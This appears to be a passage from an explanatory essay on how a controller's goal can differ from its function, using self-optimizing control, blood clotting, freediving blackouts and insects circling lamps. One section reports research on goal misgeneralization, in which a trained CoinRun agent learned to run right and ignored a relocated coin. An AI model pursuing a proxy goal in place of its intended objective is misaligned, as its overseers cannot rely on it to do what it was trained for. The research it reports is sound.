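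Evolutionary biologists often talk in a similar way. According to Okasha, they may explain that female rats kill malformed offspring because they don't want to waste resources, or that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this. "Goal" here is a metaphor for evolutionary function. Okasha thinks the metaphor is useful as long as an organism's traits all contribute to its fitness. It breaks down for the infected ant, which behaves as if it had two incompatible goals. When a biologist uses the metaphor to say that an animal's goal is to reproduce, the statement is not evidence about what the animal's behaviour would restore after a disturbance.

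### Reaching a verdict

1. Choose one behaviour and decide which organism or machine it belongs to. For an artefact, also decide whose purposes count.
2. Find the goal by disturbing the possible goals separately.
3. Find the function from evidence about recent selection or from records of the design. Choose the benefit that this behaviour provides on its own, not survival in general, and do so before making the comparison.
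4. If there is no goal or no function, there is nothing to compare. If both descriptions refer to the same outcome, the goal and the function are identical.
5. Otherwise, find out whether achieving the goal helps to bring about the function or only accompanies it. If it only accompanies it, the two differ.
6. If it does help, look for cases in which the behaviour achieves the goal without the function, such as a finished nest with no surviving eggs. If there are any, the two differ, and the next thing to estimate is how often this happens.

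## Why controllers are built to regulate a proxy, and what it costs

A *proxy* is a variable that a controller regulates because it usually goes together with the outcome that matters. Dim light is a proxy for safety from fish, and the temperature of a metal strip is a proxy for a warm room. Engineers often choose to build controllers that regulate proxies, and they have methods for calculating how much worse the outcome is as a result.

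### Why not regulate the outcome itself?

Controllers often regulate a proxy because nothing can sense the outcome itself, such as a *Daphnia*'s chances of survival. Other outcomes show up too late to guide the controller. Animals eat to supply their tissues with nutrients, but digesting food and carrying the nutrients to the tissues usually takes several hours. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mistakes in action* that an animal that kept eating until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Mammals stop much sooner, partly because the stomach stretches. Similarly, a marathon runner learns the total time only at the finish.

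A controller could do without a proxy if it constantly estimated the current disturbances from its measurements and used a model of the system to recalculate the best action. Some chemical plants do this, which engineers call real-time optimisation. But Alstad, Skogestad and Hori (2008), in *Optimal measurement combinations as controlled variables*, note that it can be expensive to install and maintain. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes*, add that traditional versions often have to wait a long time for the plant to settle, and the plant loses money in the meantime.

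Even a cost that is easy to measure can be impossible to regulate. In *Self-optimizing control Theory*, the chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad (2025) advises engineers never to hold a cost at its minimum. Suppose a plant uses 100 kilowatts at the best valve setting, and more if the valve is further open or further closed. The controller can never reach a set-point of 95 kilowatts, and it can reach 110 kilowatts at two valve settings, both of which waste energy. A reading of 120 kilowatts doesn't show which way to turn the valve. Zhou and colleagues find a similar problem with regulating the gap between the actual cost and the lowest possible one. Near the minimum, a small change in the action has almost no effect on the cost, so a feedback controller has no useful signal to act on.

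### Self-optimizing control

Skogestad's alternative is to find a variable that a controller can hold constant to keep the whole system close to its best performance. He calls this *self-optimizing control*, a slightly misleading name because the controller itself optimises nothing. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala explain in *Self-Optimizing Control* that engineers use a model to study the best solution beforehand, then choose the variable based on what they learn.

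Let u be the controller's action, such as the power of a heater, and d the disturbance. The cost J(u, d) measures how bad the overall result is, so lower is better. Jopt(d) is the lowest cost that any action could achieve under that disturbance. The loss is the difference:

L = J(u, d) − Jopt(d)

Heating a house costs more in a hard winter, however good the thermostat is. The loss excludes this unavoidable extra cost and includes only what better control could have saved. A system is self-optimizing if the loss stays acceptable when the set-points are held constant.

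Halvorsen, Skogestad and colleagues, in *Optimal Selection of Controlled Variables*, trace the loss to two errors. The *set-point error*, v, arises because the best value of the controlled variable changes with the disturbance while the set-point stays where it is. The *implementation error*, n, is the difference between the variable's actual value and its set-point, and usually comes from a noisy sensor. If one unit of action changes the controlled variable by G units, then the action is wrong by (v + n)/G. Near the optimum, the loss is roughly

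L = ½ × Juu × ((v + n)/G)²

where Juu is the curvature of the cost, or how steeply it rises on either side of the best action. The rules for a good controlled variable follow from this formula:

1. Its best value should hardly depend on disturbances, which keeps v small.
2. It should be easy to measure and control accurately, which keeps n small.
3. It should respond strongly to the controller's action, which makes G large.
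4. If there are several controlled variables, they should not be closely correlated.

The first rule concerns only the variable's *best* value. Halvorsen and colleagues usually want the actual value to be sensitive to disturbances, because otherwise the controller couldn't detect them.

Skogestad's favourite illustration is a runner. A 100-metre sprinter has nothing to regulate and runs as fast as possible. A marathon runner has to choose how much power to use, and the slope of the road is a disturbance. *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2004) compares several things the runner could hold constant. One is the distance to the leader, but this is no use to someone running alone or unable to keep up. A constant speed is a poor choice on hills and may be impossible on a steep one. A constant heart rate works better because the runner automatically slows down uphill.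 Heart rate is also easy to measure and responds to effort.

Heart rate is still only a proxy for a fast time. If nerves raised a runner's heart rate, the runner would hold it at the chosen level by slowing down, but would lose time unnecessarily.

### A worked example

Halvorsen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a numerical example, which Alstad and colleagues extended. The cost is J = (u − d)², where u is the action and d is a disturbance that varies randomly with mean 0 and variance 1. The best action is always u = d, which gives Jopt(d) = 0, so the loss is also (u − d)².

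The controller can use one of four readings: 0.1(u − d), 20u, 10u − 5d, or u. Each comes with random noise n, which is independent of d and, like d, has mean 0 and variance 1. The controller adjusts u until the noisy reading is zero.

The reading 0.1(u − d) looks ideal because, without noise, it is zero exactly when the action is best. It is also proportional to the slope of the cost, 2(u − d), which Halvorsen and colleagues show would be the ideal thing to control if noise didn't matter.

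The expected loss for each reading is the average of (u − d)². The averages of d² and n² are both 1. The average of d × n is 0, because d and n are independent and have mean 0.

- *Holding 0.1(u − d) at zero.* The controller makes 0.1(u − d) + n = 0, so u − d = −10n. The loss is 100n², which averages 100.
- *Holding 20u at zero.* Here 20u + n = 0, so u = −0.05n and u − d = −d − 0.05n. The expected loss is 1 + 0.0025 = 1.0025.
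- *Holding 10u − 5d at zero.* Here 10u − 5d + n = 0, so u = 0.5d − 0.1n and u − d = −0.5d − 0.1n. The expected loss is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26.
- *Holding u at zero.* Here u + n = 0, so u = −n and u − d = −d − n. The expected loss is 1 + 1 = 2.

| Reading held at zero | Loss from the disturbance | Loss from noise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20u | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 |
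| 10u − 5d | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Alstad and colleagues get the same four totals by a different method, as the worst losses possible when d² + n² is at most 1.

The reading that tracks the objective exactly does worst because of noise. The action u has to change by 10 to move this reading by 1, so a noise error of 1 makes the controller move u by 10. With no controller and u left at zero, the expected loss would be only 1. The best reading, 10u − 5d, makes u follow only half of the disturbance, but noise barely affects u.

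If the sensor noise had a standard deviation below about 0.05 instead of 1, the best of the four would be 0.1(u − d). The choice of proxy therefore depends on both how closely it is related to the outcome and how well the available sensors can measure it.

Skogestad's 2025 lecture gives a similar example of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. The action u is the reflux, the condensed liquid that flows back into the column, and d is the rate at which new liquid enters. The product temperature is 0.01(u − d), so it tracks the objective exactly but hardly changes. A temperature inside the column is u − 0.8d, which tracks the objective slightly less accurately but responds a hundred times more strongly to the reflux. With the same noise as before, the expected loss is 10,000 if the controller regulates the product temperature and 1.04 if it regulates the temperature inside.

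### Markers in living things

In biology, a cue often starts or stops an action without being held at a set value. Hill and colleagues call such a cue a *marker*, a physical thing that indicates an object or event that may require action. A marker can be a feature of the object, such as its colour, or something separate that reliably accompanies it.

Their main example is blood clotting. When something damages a blood vessel, platelets, tiny cell fragments in the blood, start to form a clot. Platelets have no receptor for injury itself, so they detect it through collagen, a large protein that the damage exposes. A receptor on the platelets responds to a sequence of three amino acids (glycine, proline and hydroxyproline) that repeats along the collagen.

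Hill and colleagues suggest that this works better than responding to the injury itself because clotting has to start quickly, and injuries differ in so many ways that assessing each one would take time. Even the whole collagen molecule would be a poor cue, because it contains several thousand amino acids and different injuries would expose different amounts of it. The short sequence is always the same, and a single receptor can detect it. The sequence is a good proxy by Skogestad's standards, since it is easy to measure and means much the same from one injury to the next.

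Clotting may not be a control loop, however. Hill and colleagues doubt that feedback about how well a clot has worked is what stops it growing, so in this respect clotting may be more like a blink than a thermostat. They call preventing dangerous blood loss the *goal* of clotting, but without such feedback it is better described as the function.

Because platelets respond to the marker, they can form clots where there is no injury. The same amino-acid sequence can be exposed on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, and the clot that forms there can block the artery. The immune system makes similar errors. It attacks the body's own cells when their molecules resemble those of an infection, and it misses microbes whose molecules resemble the body's.

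Markers also make mimicry possible, because a mimic has to copy only the marker. The young of some parasitic birds sing like the host's own chicks, so the host feeds them. Some flowers look like wounded insects and attract flies, which pollinate them. The Venus flytrap smells like food and eats the flies that follow the smell. Mimicry is harder to deal with than the noise in the worked example. The noise didn't depend on what the controller did, whereas the flytrap produces its smell because flies respond to it.

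Hill and colleagues argue that mistakes and mimicry are possible only because organisms respond to markers instead of the things themselves. This is convincing for mistakes of identification. But as they note, a clot can also form too late or grow too large, and this could happen even if the marker were accurate.

Almost anything can serve as a proxy if it is reliable and quick enough. Platelets could in principle respond to a different sequence just as well. Inherited proxies change only over generations, but an animal can learn a better one within its lifetime. If a sound regularly comes before food, for example, the animal comes to treat it as a sign of food.

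### Working backwards from what cells regulate

A single cell can't recalculate its best overall behaviour from moment to moment, so Skogestad infers that natural selection must have given cells simple self-optimizing strategies. In his 2004 paper, he suggests that if biologists could identify the variables that cells control, they could try "reverse engineering" to find the cost function that nature has been minimising.

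The worked example shows one reason it is hard to infer a system's cost function from what it regulates. Suppose an observer discovers that a system holds 10u − 5d at zero. Apart from noise, this makes u equal to half of d, which would be perfect if the cost function were (u − ½d)², so the observer might well conclude that it is. The actual cost function is (u − d)², and the system regulates 10u − 5d because it is the best single reading available. To infer the cost function correctly, the observer would have to know what else the system could have sensed, and how noisy those readings would have been.

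Different cost functions can also lead to the same controlled variable. Another of Skogestad's examples is a refinery that blends petrol from several ingredients as cheaply as possible. If the price of one ingredient changes slightly, the best variable to control stays the same and only its set-point needs to change, so an observer who knew the variable but not the set-point would learn nothing about the prices. A single cost function can also fit many controlled variables. In the petrol example, if measurements are perfect, infinitely many combinations of the ingredients' flow rates could be controlled with zero loss.

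The method also assumes that selection has found a good solution to the cell's present problems, and not just to those of its ancestors.

Skogestad's suggestion is more useful as a source of hypotheses, especially if biologists also study what changes the set-point. In *Daphnia*, the bile salt that changes the preferred light level is a better clue to what selection favoured than the light level itself. Biological set-points often change like this. *Work on self-optimizing control* says that, to include biological systems, the definition of self-optimizing control should possibly refer to "controlling the right variables" instead of constant set-points.

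### Combining measurements

Two mediocre readings can make one good one. In the worked example, multiply 10u − 5d by 4 and subtract 20u:

4(10u − 5d) − 20u = 20(u − d)

This combination tracks the objective exactly, as 0.1(u − d) did, but responds 200 times as strongly. Its noise has variance 4² + 1² = 17, so the expected loss is 17/20² = 0.0425, about a sixth of the loss from the best single reading. The reading 20u was almost useless by itself because it contains no information about the disturbance, but here it shows how much of the other reading is due to the controller's own action.

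Alstad and colleagues calculated the best weights for two readings. These weights allow a small error from the disturbance but reduce the noise, which lowers the loss to 0.0406. Using all four readings lowers it only to 0.0405, so the other two add very little.

A marathon runner could combine heart rate and speed into one measure. In Skogestad's illustrative figures, each degree of upward slope raises the best heart rate by 0.25 beats per minute and lowers the best speed by 0.2 metres per second. Heart rate plus 1.25 times speed therefore has the same best value on every slope. Suppose a runner does best on the flat at 150 beats per minute and 3 metres per second, for a combined value of 153.75. On a two-degree slope, the best heart rate is 150.5 and the best speed is 2.6, which also give 153.75.

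The number of measurements a controller needs depends on the number of disturbances. With perfect sensors and small disturbances, zero loss is possible if there are at least as many independent measurements as actions and disturbances combined. Skogestad applies this to a central bank that adjusts interest rates to hold inflation constant, as a proxy for national wealth. Consumers' mood, oil prices, wars and new technology disturb the economy, so inflation alone is unlikely to always be enough. With real sensors, the loss can't be zero however many measurements there are, because each one adds its own error.

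Fewer measurements than zero loss requires are often good enough. Alstad and colleagues describe a carbon dioxide refrigeration cycle, such as an air conditioner might use, with one action and three disturbances. Zero loss would require four measurements. The best single variable was the amount of carbon dioxide in the condenser, but that is very difficult to measure, so they combined the pressure with one temperature. The target pressure rises by 8.53 bar for each degree of increase in the carbon dioxide's temperature before the valve. In a detailed model, the losses were very small for all the disturbances.

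Alstad and colleagues calculated their weights for small changes around normal conditions and recommend checking the result with a fuller model. Zhou and colleagues are developing methods that cover a plant's whole operating range, but so far their theory concerns measurements without noise.

### Updating the set-point

A slower loop can correct for a proxy's error by changing its set-point. In a typical chemical plant, the controllers act within seconds or minutes, and a higher layer updates their set-points about once an hour. Jäschke and colleagues note that this higher layer is often a human operator who relies on experience. Similarly, when a lamp warms a thermostat and leaves the house too cold, a person who feels cold and turns up the dial acts as the higher layer.

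The higher loop helps only if it has information that the lower one lacks. In the worked example, the ideal set-point for 10u − 5d is 5d, because this makes u equal to d apart from noise. If the higher loop had the exact value of d, the expected loss would fall from 0.26 to 0.01. If it instead has a reading of d with independent noise of variance 1 and uses that reading unadjusted, the loss is still 0.26, because the new noise adds as much loss as the correction removes. If it halves the reading to allow for the noise, the loss falls to 0.135.

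The higher loop may also depend on a proxy. For example, the bile salt that adjusts the light level for *Daphnia* is only a marker for fish.

### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor of the same kind reduces only the loss from noise. The controller in the worked example would need to average 385 independent readings of 0.1(u − d) to do as well as it does with one reading of 10u − 5d. Averaging readings of 10u − 5d would barely help, because 0.25 of the 0.26 loss comes from the disturbance.

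A second sensor helps detect when a proxy departs from the outcome only if it measures something different, or at least goes wrong for different reasons. If a lamp is warming a thermostat, a second thermometer across the room would show the discrepancy, but one next to the thermostat would warm up too. Mammals have several signals that help to end a meal, including hormones and the stretching of the stomach and small intestine, which probably makes it harder for one misleading signal to stop them eating too soon.

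Sometimes it is better to do without a proxy. Skogestad says that for an easily modelled system such as the petrol blend, recalculating the best action may take less effort than finding a good variable to hold constant. For complex plants he prefers layers of simple controllers. He argues in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that engineers can design these with only limited information about the process.

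## How the difference shows when conditions change

In ordinary conditions, it is hard to tell whether a controller regulates a proxy or the outcome that matters. It becomes much easier when something separates the two. Breathing hard before a dive disrupts the usual relationship between carbon dioxide and oxygen levels in the blood, and a lamp at night can make the brightest direction differ from the upward direction. In a video game, a programmer can move the reward.

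### Holding one's breath

The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. In *The physiology of survival*, Baker, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe two sets of sensors that contribute to this urge, one in the brainstem and one in the arteries of the neck and the arch of the aorta. Both respond to acidity, which rises with carbon dioxide. Only those in the arteries also respond to oxygen.

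An experimenter can raise carbon dioxide while keeping oxygen plentiful. Elia, Gennser and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of hyperventilation on repeated breath-holding while in a fasting state*, had nine people breathe in and out of a bag that at first contained 95.4% oxygen and 4.6% carbon dioxide. The participants breathed as they felt the urge to, and they breathed harder as carbon dioxide built up, although they had far more oxygen than they needed.

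Breathing has at least two functions, to take in oxygen and to get rid of carbon dioxide. The level of carbon dioxide matters in its own right, since too little can reduce blood flow to the brain. The level also serves as a proxy for the oxygen supply, which a diver needs to stay conscious.

Oxygen normally falls as carbon dioxide rises, because the body produces carbon dioxide as it uses oxygen. For every ten molecules of oxygen it uses, the body makes ten of carbon dioxide when it burns carbohydrate, about eight when it burns protein and about seven when it burns fat. Fasting makes the body burn more fat, so it produces slightly less carbon dioxide for the same amount of oxygen. In an earlier experiment that Elia and colleagues describe, people who had fasted for 14 hours held their breath for longer. They started breathing again at about the same level of carbon dioxide as usual, but with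 less oxygen left.

Hyperventilating, which means breathing more than the body needs, weakens the link between carbon dioxide and oxygen levels much further. It quickly clears carbon dioxide from the lungs and blood but adds little oxygen, because a healthy person's blood at rest already carries about 98% of the oxygen it can hold.

Pernett, Bergenhed and colleagues (2023) measured the result in *Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response*. Their 18 volunteers had little or no freediving experience. Each lay face down with their face in 15 °C water and held their breath as long as they could, five times in a row with two minutes' rest between holds. In one series they breathed normally before each hold, and in the other they hyperventilated for 15 seconds. The researchers measured the gases in the last part of each exhaled breath, which roughly matches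 the gas deep in the lungs. Some equipment failed, so these readings come from 13 people. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

| Average of five breath-holds | After normal breathing | After hyperventilating |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hold | 111 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Carbon dioxide at the start | 29.0 mmHg | 17.4 mmHg |
| Carbon dioxide at the end | 40.3 mmHg | 38.5 mmHg |
| Oxygen at the start | 121.6 mmHg | 137.2 mmHg |
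| Oxygen at the end | 89.4 mmHg | 83.4 mmHg |
| Lowest oxygen saturation of the blood | 93.6% | 90.6% |

Hyperventilating before a breath hold lowered the starting level of carbon dioxide by 11.6 mmHg, but by the end of the hold the difference had shrunk to 1.8 mmHg. People held on until carbon dioxide had almost reached its usual stopping level. By then oxygen, which had started 15.6 mmHg higher than usual, was 6 mmHg lower.

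The volunteers knew whether they had hyperventilated, so some may have tried harder when they expected to last longer. Expectation is less likely to explain the timing of involuntary contractions of the breathing muscles. In the seven people who had these contractions in every hold, the contractions began 112 seconds into the hold after hyperventilation and 89 seconds into the hold after normal breathing.

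Oxygen does not seem to have fallen any faster after hyperventilation. When the shorter holds ended, saturation averaged 96.4% after normal breathing, compared with 96.0% at the same point after hyperventilation. The extra fall probably came from holding on for longer. It also grew with repetition. From the first hold to the fifth, the lowest saturation stayed about the same after normal breathing, but after hyperventilation it dropped from 94.0% to 86.7%, and four people reached 75% or less.

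### Why a blackout can come without warning

A diver can lose consciousness without first feeling a strong need to breathe if oxygen falls low enough before carbon dioxide has built up again. Elia and colleagues cite an estimate that people lose consciousness when their arterial oxygen pressure falls to about 27 mmHg. The averages in the table are far above this, but the people at most risk can be well below average. In their own experiment, Elia and colleagues asked nine people who had fasted for 12 hours to hold their breath three times after breathing normally and three times after hyperventilating. They stopped any hold in which oxygen saturation fell to about 65%, which happened in eight of the 27 holds after hyperventilation and one of the 27 after normal breathing. Nobody blacked out, so the experiment measured how close people came to blacking out, not how often they would have.

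Swimming increases the danger because working muscles use oxygen quickly. Baker and colleagues point out that a swimmer can then lose consciousness very soon after first feeling the urge to breathe.

Coming up from depth also disrupts the usual relation between the two gases. At 10 metres, the pressure on a diver is twice that at the surface, which doubles the pressure of the oxygen in the lungs. If that oxygen pressure has fallen to 60 mmHg by the time the diver starts to ascend, it would be 30 mmHg at the surface, even if the diver used no oxygen on the way up. Oxygen can then pass from the blood back into the lungs, and the diver may black out just before reaching the air.

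The body also responds directly to low oxygen, but less strongly than to carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide alone had determined when the volunteers gave up, its final level would have been the same in both series. It was 1.8 mmHg lower after hyperventilation, and Pernett and colleagues conclude that low oxygen helped to trigger the urge to breathe. This is plausible, but Baker and colleagues also list how long the breathing muscles have been inactive as a cause of the urge, and that time was also longer after hyperventilation. Whatever the explanation, the response to low oxygen was too weak to end the holds at the usual oxygen level.

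Trained divers may have even less protection. Pernett, Mulder and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward a hyperventilation detection system in freediving* that training seems to weaken the response to low oxygen. They told 21 freedivers not to hyperventilate, but the divers' carbon dioxide still averaged only 29 to 31 mmHg before each breath-hold. The divers were breathing at a normal rate but too deeply, without noticing. By contrast, the Ama, professional divers in Japan and Korea, do not hyperventilate. They can make more than 100 dives in a session and rarely report blackouts.

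### Insects around a lamp

Many flying insects keep their backs toward the brightest part of their surroundings, a behaviour called the dorsal light response. Its probable function is to keep the insect upright. An insect's wings push it roughly toward its own back, so if it tilts, it veers sideways. Small insects can't glide or rely on their shape to keep them level, and most of their other senses measure how fast they are turning, not which way up they are. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been brighter than the ground, even at night, so an insect with its back to the light has normally been the right way up.

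A lamp breaks this connection. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) reports 477 recordings of insects from ten orders flying around lamps in Costa Rica. Some insects circled the lamp while leaning toward it, some climbed steeply as they flew away from it until they stalled, and others flew over it, turned upside down and dived to the ground. All three behaviours were rare in the dark.

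In the laboratory, the researchers used motion capture, which tracks reflective markers, to measure insects' body positions in flight. They flew two kinds of dragonfly (the common darter and the migrant hawker), two species of yellow underwing moth and Lorquin's atlas moth in a tent two metres across, with an ultraviolet or white lamp as the only visible light. They scored the direction of each insect's tilt from 1 (directly toward the lamp) to −1 (directly away). Each kind of insect averaged between 0.79 and 0.84, compared with 0.17 for common darters in the dark. Common darters typically tilted by about 12 degrees under ordinary overhead light and 44 degrees near a lamp. For yellow underwings, the figures were 14 and 48 degrees.

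These experiments work much like the test for the controlled variable, because they separate several possible goals.

- *Reaching the lamp.* The insects mostly flew at right angles to the direction of the lamp, not toward it.
- *Keeping a compass bearing.* According to an old theory, insects steer by the moon and mistake lamps for it. An insect doing this would keep the lamp on the same side of its body. The researchers switched off one lamp and switched on another while wild insects were circling. In 25 of the 37 recordings in which an insect moved to the second lamp, it began circling in the opposite direction, with the lamp on its other side.
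- *Staying upright.* When the researchers shone an ultraviolet lamp down onto a white sheet on the ground, insects flying over the sheet turned over and crashed. An insect that strongly controlled its angle to gravity would have corrected this.
- *Keeping its back to the light.* This fits all three results. It also predicts that light from above should do no harm, and insects did fly normally beneath a white sheet lit from below, which spread the light overhead like a sky.

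Fabian and colleagues also simulated insects that tilted toward a lamp. The simulated insects circled, stalled and turned over like real ones, and most stayed near the lamp. Without the tilt, they flew away from it at a typical speed of nearly two metres per second. The simulation also included a weaker tendency to tilt back toward true vertical. Real insects may have a similar tendency, since they usually leaned partly toward the lamp instead of turning fully onto their sides.

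### Exceptions and later evidence on insects

Not every insect behaved like this. Three oleander hawkmoths flew straight over the lamps in 71 recorded flights, with an average tilt score of only 0.24. Vinegar flies (*Drosophila*) flew equally well with the light above or below them. These insects must have some other way of staying upright, at least in these conditions. Yet Fabian and colleagues can't explain why lamps outdoors readily trap oleander hawkmoths. Wavelength also mattered for various other flies, which crashed when ultraviolet light came from below but not when white light did.

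It is also unclear why insects don't tilt toward a low moon, as they would if they simply kept their backs toward the brightest thing in view. Fabian and colleagues suggest that insects' eyes may adapt to uneven natural brightness, but this description of their goal is probably still incomplete.

The experiments better explain why insects stay near a lamp than why they arrive. Fabian and colleagues did not test attraction over long distances. They cite one experiment in which only two of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it, which suggests that lamps mainly trap passing insects.

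Two other studies bear on this less directly. In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) exposed 428 wild moths of 64 species to pulses of light like those from passing cars. Pulses from one type of cool white LED made the moths more likely to fly erratically, but also more likely to fly to the light. So some moths may head for a light after all, at least when it first appears. *Reducing the fatal attraction of nocturnal insects* compared road lights at a dark site in Germany. Shielded lamps with a narrower beam attracted hardly more insects than unlit lamps, while dimming conventional lamps to a fifth of their brightness had no significant effect. This fits the idea that the direction of the light matters, but insects also can't be drawn to a lamp they can't see.

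The tilt toward light has been measured, but its function is inferred. In the experiments with sheets, insects stayed upright when the light came from above, and many lost control when it came from below. This is good evidence of what the response does for insects now. The claim that natural selection favoured it for this reason rests on more general evidence, mainly that the response is widespread among insects and that the sky has always been a reliable guide to which way is up.

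### A trained agent and a moved coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play it, rewarding the agent for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that simply moved right earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. When they changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it, the agent did so all 114 times it got there, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

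An agent that had merely failed would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted such runs separately, and their agent still avoided the obstacles. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent mostly picked up the coin on its way right.

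Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why training can leave such a goal in place. If the two goals call for different behavior in only one training level in a hundred, an agent that pursues the wrong one loses very little reward. Training methods that select the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible worked better, but not perfectly.

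Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents behave consistently in unfamiliar situations. They trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. They used some of each agent's choices to calculate a score for each object. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents that had merely broken down would have been much less predictable.

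### A different goal or a malfunction?

A controller that fails at its function may have a goal that differs from that function, or it may have broken down. If the contact in a thermostat sticks open, the boiler never fires, the room goes cold, and the thermostat no longer restores any temperature. A thermostat with a lamp warming its sensor also lets the room go cold, but it still regulates the temperature at the sensor and would heat the room properly again once somebody removed the lamp.

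One of the older theories about insects and lamps describes a malfunction, in which the light blinds their sensitive night eyes and makes them fly erratically. Fabian and colleagues reply that the flight paths are too predictable for this. Blindness should also not depend so much on where the light comes from, yet the lit white sheets disrupted flight when they were below the insects but not when they were above them.

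The volunteers who hyperventilated felt the need to breathe at nearly the usual level of carbon dioxide, so their breathing control was not malfunctioning either. However, Baker and colleagues explain that an extreme lack of oxygen impairs the brain and can dull the urge to breathe. In a blackout, a healthy control system may therefore let oxygen fall so far that the system itself is damaged.

A system can also malfunction and still have a goal. If somebody bends the strip in a thermostat so that it reads 3 degrees too high, a setting of 21 °C will keep the room near 18 °C, even when the weather changes. Removing an outside influence would not correct the error, because the fault is in the strip.

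### What such cases can and cannot prove

Some insects keep their backs to a light while they fall out of the air, and this case alone shows that a goal and a function differ.

It is harder to show that a system does not control the other outcome at all. The urge to breathe responds somewhat to oxygen, and insects may respond somewhat to gravity, but an experimenter who saw only the blackout or the crash could easily miss these responses.

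The exact goal can also remain uncertain. Hyperventilation lowers both carbon dioxide and acidity, so the breath-holding experiments can't show which of them the body regulates. Since the sensors respond to acidity, acidity may be the better description of the goal.

We can learn little about which of two outcomes is the function from seeing them separate. The trained agent's function is easy to identify because the researchers wrote down what they would reward. The function of the urge to breathe is harder to identify because people need both to take in oxygen and to get rid of carbon dioxide, and the experiments don't show how much each need influenced the urge's evolution.

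These cases also can't show how often a goal and function diverge in practice, because the experimenters chose conditions to make them diverge. For the Ama, carbon dioxide seems to be a good enough guide through a whole day's diving. To estimate how often it fails, we would have to count blackouts among all dives, including the many that nobody records because nothing went wrong.

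## Whether the difference is a general feature of control systems

The diver who blacks out and the insect that crashes near a lamp might suggest that control systems in general have goals that differ from their functions. That could mean at least four things:

- *Distinct concepts:* "goal" and "function" mean different things.
- *Possible divergence:* any control system could reach its goal without serving its function.
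- *Common divergence:* most actual control systems often do this.
- *Growing divergence:* selection or optimisation widens the gap.

One clear example can show that a control system's goal and function can differ, but it would take a survey of such systems to show that they commonly do.

### Distinct concepts

A behaviour's goal is what it restores, and its function is why it exists, so "goal" and "function" would differ in meaning even if every goal coincided with a function. Similarly, a triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, but "equal sides" and "equal angles" mean different things.

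Goal and function coincide more often on theories that tie goals to past selection. Even on those theories, a blink can have a function without a goal. Okasha's objection about causal chains is also compatible with the distinction, because it concerns how many cases count as real differences.

### Possible divergence: the argument from sensing

A controller responds only to its signal, so it can't respond to the difference between two states of the world that produce the same signal, even if the functional outcome occurs in only one of them. If the signal is at its set-point, the controller will leave either state as it is.

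Reaching the goal therefore guarantees the function only if every reachable state with the signal at its set-point also has the functional outcome. In symbols, let h(x) be the signal that a state x produces, r the set-point, R the set of states that can occur and F the set of states with the functional outcome. The condition is

{x in R : h(x) = r} ⊆ F

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

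A float valve can meet this condition. Suppose a farmer needs a tank to hold at least 100 litres of water for cattle. The tank has straight sides and a floor area of 0.2 square metres, and the valve lets in water until the float is 50 cm above the floor. The tank then holds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 cubic metres, or 100 litres. The water pressure may vary and the cattle may drink more in hot weather, but whenever the float is at 50 cm, the farmer has enough water.

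Suppose silt washes into the tank and settles in a solid layer 10 cm deep. The float still comes to rest at 50 cm, now with only 40 cm of water (80 litres) under it. The valve has not changed, but the possible states now include some in which the float is at its set-point and the tank holds too little water.

It is physically possible for goal and function to diverge in nearly every controller whose function goes beyond controlling its own signal, because something can always interfere with a sensor. For example, the float might jam at 50 cm while the cattle drink the tank dry. But in many well-designed controllers, including the valve in a clean tank, goal and function can't diverge under the conditions the system normally meets.

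Many real controllers leave a small error, as the thermostat did when it settled at 20.2 °C with a set-point of 21 °C, so the functional outcome also has to occur when the signal is only close to its set-point. A controller with several sensors or a memory can distinguish more states, which makes the condition easier to meet. For example, the valve could allow for the silt if a probe measured it.

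The guarantee also does not hold in reverse, because the farmer can have enough water when the valve is not at its goal. After heavy rain, for example, the tank might hold 130 litres, with the float well above 50 cm.

### When the function is to hold the signal steady

The claim that goal and function could diverge in any control system has trivial counterexamples. Suppose an examiner asks a student to build a circuit that holds the reading on a particular meter at 5 volts, and gives marks for nothing else. Holding that reading at 5 volts is both the circuit's goal and its function, so the circuit can't reach its goal without serving its function.

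Such cases are probably rare, because people usually want a steady signal for some further purpose. Suppose the student later uses the circuit to power a lamp through a long wire. The circuit measures the voltage at its own terminals and holds it at 5 volts, but if the wire has a resistance of 0.1 ohms and carries 2 amps, the voltage drops by 0.2 volts along the wire and the lamp gets only 4.8. The circuit does its job if its function is to hold its terminals at 5 volts, but not if its function is to give the lamp 5 volts. Even the exam has a further purpose, which is to find out whether the student understands circuits, and a copied circuit would hold the meter at 5 volts without showing that.

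An evolved controller always has some further effect, because selection can favour holding a signal steady only if doing so affects survival or reproduction. In biology, the trivial case arises only if someone chooses to call the steady signal itself the function.

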